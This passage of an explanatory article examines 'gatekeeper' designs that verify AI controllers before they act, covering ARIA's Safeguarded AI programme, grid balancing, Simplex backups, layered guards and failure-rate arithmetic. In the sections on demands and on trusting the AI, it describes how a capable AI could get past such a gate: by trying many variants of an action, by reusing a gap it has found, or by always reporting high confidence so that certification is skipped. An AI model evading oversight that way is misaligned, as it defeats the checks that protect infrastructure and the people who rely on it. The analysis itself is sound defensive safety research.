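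Engineers could prove the whole controller safe before they switch it on. For a large grid this might take an impossible amount of computing, so Dalrymple also allowed for checks during operation. In that version, the AI proposes a plan for the next few minutes, and the gatekeeper accepts it only with a valid proof that the plan is safe starting from the grid's present state. If the proof fails, a more cautious backup controller takes over. A monitor also checks whether new measurements still match the world model's predictions.

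### Why ARIA changed course

Dalrymple's aims went beyond running the grid better. He argued in the thesis that rival countries might find it rational to use the most powerful AI only behind gatekeepers, if AI used this way could earn more than about 5% of what unrestricted AI would and could make the world safe from rogue AI within 15 years.

In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the programme's machine-learning part, which would have given one organisation £18 million to develop AI for building and verifying such controllers. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that new models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

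ARIA then dropped the next phase of its work on physical applications, for a reason that is more damaging to the gatekeeper idea. The demonstrations were meant to show a much safer way of offering powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service, on the assumption that high-risk AI might not become openly available. ARIA now says on its programme page that this assumption is false. A gatekeeper cannot restrain people who run a similar model without one, just as a switch on one inlet pipe cannot stop the flow through another.

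Ammann, who had succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, added in a new thesis in May that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely (Ammann, 2026). ARIA has moved the £18 million into an open-source toolkit that would let many AI agents produce formally verified software, hardware designs and control systems. It is also spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android devices.

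The original design is now one possible use of the toolkit. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller that engineers would certify together, and still lists grid balancing among the examples. But with the phase cancelled, ARIA has no firm plan to test a gatekeeper on a working grid.

The newer work may be closer to the industrial precedents than the gatekeeper was. In November 2025, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, which once communicated over dedicated wires and now use the internet. A firewall is a safety gate that only has to block the connections its rules forbid. A proof that it follows those rules would cover every possible message, including those that testers would not think to send.

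### Five conditions

The safety gates in plants and brokerages depend on five conditions, though neither kind of gate meets all of them fully. The grid gatekeeper compares with them as follows:

| Condition | Tank interlock | Broker's check | Grid gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hazard that can be measured | Liquid level | Price, size and exposure, but not intent | Frequency and the load on each line |
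| A known safe state | Closed valve | Usually an unsent order | Control by a backup that can still cope |
| Few demands | Usually less than one a year | No | Depends on the AI controller |
| A failure rate that can be estimated | Yes, for random hardware faults | The rule does not require one | Only if the world model is right |
| An owner independent of what is gated | The plant's own company | The broker, not its customer | Not settled |

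With the first condition in mind, Dalrymple sought possible applications in systems that scientists already understand and can measure in detail. A grid qualifies, but a general-purpose assistant does not. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that must never offer harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

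The same paper ranks safety specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in every context. A tank interlock or a price limit would fit level 3, for handwritten rules about limited properties. Higher levels would provide more safety if they succeed, but levels 6 and 7 also give the gate a much wider remit, which at level 7 would have no boundary.

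The grid's safe state is harder to define than a closed valve. If the gatekeeper blocked every plan, nobody would be balancing the grid. The IEC warns about processes like this, which are safe only under continuing control. The backup controller solves this problem only if it takes over early enough. Suppose it relies on a gas-fired station that needs ten minutes to start, and the AI proposes to run the batteries down until they could cover a shortfall for only five minutes. The frequency would stay at 50 hertz throughout, so a gate that checked only frequency would accept the plan. If a large power station then failed, the batteries would run out five minutes before the gas-fired station could start.

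The gate therefore has to check that the backup could still recover the grid after each action. Aerospace engineers already use this approach, known as the Simplex architecture. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI in mission-critical engineering, describes how a Simplex system switches to a verified fallback as it nears the edge of its safe range. According to *ADMITBench* (2026), a later version works even when engineers cannot inspect the main controller. This version suits AI, but someone still has to build a trustworthy backup, which is a large project for a grid.

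Independence is a weak point of the 2024 design. Dalrymple planned to build both the controller and the gatekeeper's AI components by fine-tuning copies of one pre-trained model in different ways. If the original model had a blind spot, one copy might leave a danger out of the world model and another might propose an action that caused it. The proof checker would accept the action because the proof would be correct for the flawed world model. The engineers who audit the world model would have to notice the omission.

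The gate should also trust the AI it checks as little as possible. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) contrasts a safe and an unsafe way of using the AI's suggestions. The gate may let the AI choose among actions the gate has already certified, since this can only narrow the choice. But if the gate skips certification whenever the AI reports high confidence, an AI that always reports high confidence can bypass certification.

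By analogy with the SEC's rule, the company that supplies the AI controller should not be able to change the gatekeeper. The grid operator could own the gatekeeper, but an operator that saves money with every accepted plan has a financial reason to loosen the checks, as does a broker that earns fees. Ammann treats the institutions around such systems as an open problem. One difficulty is that outsiders need to know that a proof refers to the system actually in use.

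### Ten thousand actions a day

How often a gate has to act can matter more than how well it works. Suppose an AI system takes 10,000 actions a day, one in 10,000 of them is dangerous, and the gate misses one dangerous action in 1,000. The expected number of failures is:

10,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 0.001 a day

That is one failure in 1,000 days, or about every 2.7 years. Now put a gate with the same miss rate in a plant that needs it once in ten years:

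0.1 × 1/1,000 = 0.0001 a year

The plant's expected failure rate is one in 10,000 years. The two gates are equally reliable on each demand, but the AI system places 3,650 times as many demands on its gate.

To match the plant, the AI's gate could miss only about one dangerous action in 3.65 million. Even SIL 4, the strictest safety integrity level, does not require better than one failure in 100,000 demands. On the IEC's separate scale for functions that act often, one failure in 1,000 days is about 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour, four times the maximum rate for SIL 1. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, put the limit for catastrophic failures in airliners at about 10⁻⁹ an hour, some 40,000 times lower than one failure in 1,000 days.

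False alarms also add up. If the gate wrongly blocks one harmless action in 1,000, it will block about ten harmless actions and one dangerous one each day. Reviewers who find that most blocked actions were harmless may soon start releasing them without looking, as traders do with warnings that are usually wrong.

The most effective remedy may be to improve the AI system instead of the gate. If only one action in ten million were dangerous, the same gate would fail about once in 2,700 years. Tank interlocks also benefit from seldom having to act, because the ordinary controls usually work, and a gatekeeper likewise still needs an AI system that behaves well most of the time.

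All these figures assume that failures are independent, so that each dangerous action has its own one-in-1,000 chance of getting through. A capable AI that was looking for a way through would break that assumption. It could start by trying many versions of the same action. If the gate wrongly accepts each version with probability α, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of n versions is:

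1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

With α at 0.001, an AI that tries 1,000 versions has a 63% chance of success. Limiting it to three attempts before a person investigates would reduce this to 0.3%.

The gate's errors may also repeat. If it always accepts a certain kind of dangerous action, the AI can find that gap once and use it every time. One dangerous action a day would then get through, instead of one every 2.7 years. The one-in-1,000 figure would still be a correct average over the dangerous actions in the original tests, but it would no longer be the rate at which the AI's dangerous actions got through. The formula for PFDavg, the average probability of failure on demand, leaves out deliberate attacks for much the same reason.

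Testing can establish only fairly modest reliability. To be 95% confident that a gate misses no more than one dangerous action in 1,000, testers must run about 3,000 dangerous examples without a miss. For one in 3.65 million, they must run about 11 million. Bloomfield and Rushby add that the tests must be a fair sample of what the system will meet in use, and that the future must resemble the past. An AI that changes its behaviour in response to the gate violates both requirements.

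Engineers therefore test critical systems and also examine their design closely. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if nothing else is known about a system that has run for a given time without failure, it has only about an even chance of running for as long again. If engineers already have good grounds to be 95% confident that it contains no faults, the same record makes it likely to run for another ten times as long. They can reach that confidence for a small program with a clear job, but not yet for a large neural network, because its designers do not understand in enough detail how it works.

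### Objections to guaranteed safety

A proof could make millions of tests unnecessary, but critics of guaranteed-safe AI doubt that anyone can build a world model good enough to support one. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model does not have to be exact. Where people's actions can't be predicted, the model can include everything they might do, and the AI's plan must be safe in every case.

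This reply is sound in principle but can be expensive. If the grid model forecasts demand of 30 gigawatts, give or take one, a safe plan needs about one gigawatt of power stations in reserve. If the margin of error is ten gigawatts, the plan needs ten gigawatts in reserve, which could easily cost more than the AI saves. With a vague enough model, the gatekeeper would reject every plan.

The model can also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show how to allow for this in a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability of at least:

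(1 − ε)ⁿ

If the gatekeeper checks the grid every five minutes and ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee is about 97% over a day of 288 steps but only about 0.003% over a year. The grid might still run safely, since many errors in the model would be harmless, but over a year the proof would give no reason to expect it. Keeping the guarantee at 99% for a year would require an ε of about one in ten million, and it is hard to see how engineers would establish such a figure.

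A correct model is no help if the gatekeeper misjudges the grid's present state. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that moves at 1.2 metres a second and needs 0.95 metres to stop. If something blocks its view and its sensors can confirm only 0.8 metres of clear floor, the gate should stop it. But if the gate relies on an old map that shows the aisle as empty, it will approve the movement. The stuck gauge at Buncefield and the missing prices at Citi had similar effects. The paper suggests that the gate should approve only actions that are safe in every state the robot might plausibly be in, though this again blocks more good actions.

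Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is an advantage because engineers can inspect and correct written assumptions. They argue less convincingly that if an AI can predict the world well enough to carry out a dangerous plan, people should be able to build a sufficiently accurate model. The AI needs to predict the results of only one plan, but the gatekeeper's model must be accurate for every plan the AI might propose.

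Critics also complain that supporters use easy cases to show that guarantees are possible and hard cases to show that they are necessary. Grids and aircraft are comparatively well understood, but much of the concern about advanced AI involves systems that talk to people and act in many domains. Supporters accept that the approach is a poor fit for chatbots, but answer that many narrow applications could still protect infrastructure that a hostile AI might attack. This is a reasonable defence of the research, but it gives up on the gatekeeper as a general answer to dangerous AI.

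Critics have also asked why a system with a guarantee would need a monitor and a backup. It needs them because the guarantee holds only while the world matches the model, and the monitor is meant to detect when it does not. Process plants similarly compare the actual number of demands on an interlock with the number they assumed. The combination makes sense, although the word "guaranteed" suggests more certainty than it provides.

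The lack of a large working example is harder to answer, especially now that ARIA has cancelled the phase that might have produced one. Ammann points to HACMS, a US defence research programme, where verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. This is good evidence for verified code but weaker evidence for a grid gatekeeper, which would also have to model weather, equipment and people.

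AI is making proofs much easier to find, so writing the specification is becoming the hard part, as in Rashie's design for trading agents. Ammann acknowledges in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting the specification and its assumptions right for a real system remains hard. *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026), which proposes checking proofs while AI systems run, adds that a valid proof does not make the specification legitimate. Someone still has to decide how large a blackout risk is acceptable and whose power to cut first, which a proof checker cannot do.

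### Simple guards in layers

Bloomfield and Rushby consider guaranteed-safe AI speculative and recommend a more traditional approach. They would trust the AI as little as possible and surround it with guards, separate components that check its behaviour during operation. The last guard should contain no AI and be simple enough for engineers to understand almost completely.

A drone that must stay inside a fixed area is a good candidate for a gatekeeper. Ordinary navigation and guidance systems can locate the drone and turn it back at the boundary, however the AI behaves. A self-driving car is much harder to guard because the gatekeeper has to recognise people and vehicles, which usually takes AI. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and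 an unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A gatekeeper that used the same information would have had the same problem.

On this view, the grid is closer to the drone. Conventional instruments measure frequency and the load on each line, and a simple program could reject any plan that exceeded fixed limits. The program would also reject some good plans that a full proof would have allowed, so the grid operator would give up some savings for a gate its engineers could understand.

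Simple guards tend to act crudely and often. Bloomfield and Rushby address this by adding layers, as nuclear power stations do. The ordinary control system runs the reactor, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. The limitation system mainly serves to make shutdowns rare, and it does not have to be extremely reliable. An AI gate also needs shutdowns to be rare.

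Suppose the AI system from the earlier example had an additional guard that stopped 99% of dangerous actions before they reached the gate. The gate would then face about four demands a year instead of 365. If the guard and the gate failed independently, a dangerous action would get past both about once in 270 years. But if one dangerous action in 10,000 could get past both for the same reason, this would happen about once in 25 years.

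Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards that differ in their design, sensors and training data, but they warn against multiplying the guards' failure rates together. It is not feasible to confirm that two systems fail independently, because some situations are difficult for any system to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby would use diverse AI guards to reduce the number of demands on the simple final guard, and base the safety claim on that final guard.

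Bloomfield and Rushby's approach works best when the AI has one specific function, since engineers can then list the hazards. A medical adviser built on a general-purpose model does not need to answer questions about chemical weapons, so its designers can block that subject. The supplier of a general-purpose model does not know how customers will use it and can add only very general guards. Bloomfield and Rushby want the more specific guards outside the model, where the company deploying it can design them for a known purpose.

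This strengthens the case for a bounded remit, but Bloomfield and Rushby do not think that guards could control an AI with general abilities beyond those of people. For such systems, and for harms that build up slowly across society, they recommend resilience, the ability to notice damage early and recover. ARIA made a similar shift in 2026, from gatekeepers to strengthening infrastructure.

### What functional safety guidance allows

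Current guidance on AI in safety-critical industries is closer to Bloomfield and Rushby's position than to ARIA's original one. According to *GURU*, European and US aviation regulators expect developers to manage AI components through a full lifecycle with independent verification, and a joint industry standard for this is still in development. According to an assessment for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, physics-based models are expected in safety-significant roles. *GURU* also reports that the main shared risk in nuclear plants' digital systems is a software fault present in every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

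Some guidance explicitly supports guarding a component that engineers cannot verify. Bloomfield and Rushby cite F3269-17, an industry guideline for unmanned aircraft, which endorses checks by conventional software during flight. They also describe UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which requires companies to track early signs that their safety claims are failing. For example, a self-driving car might be expected to stay a metre away from pedestrians, and its maker would count how often it came closer. A grid operator could count how often the AI's plans came within a small margin of the gate's limits, and so learn that demands on the gate were becoming more frequent before one got through.

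While process plants wait for the third edition of IEC 61508 and its clarification on AI, some researchers are testing AI as an adviser. In *ADMITBench*, a language model proposes an action for an industrial plant, and a separate evaluator decides whether the action is eligible and records the first check the action fails. The benchmark treats the model as untrusted, much as a broker treats a customer's order. It also does not treat the evaluator as a certified safety system, so a real plant would still need its ordinary interlocks.
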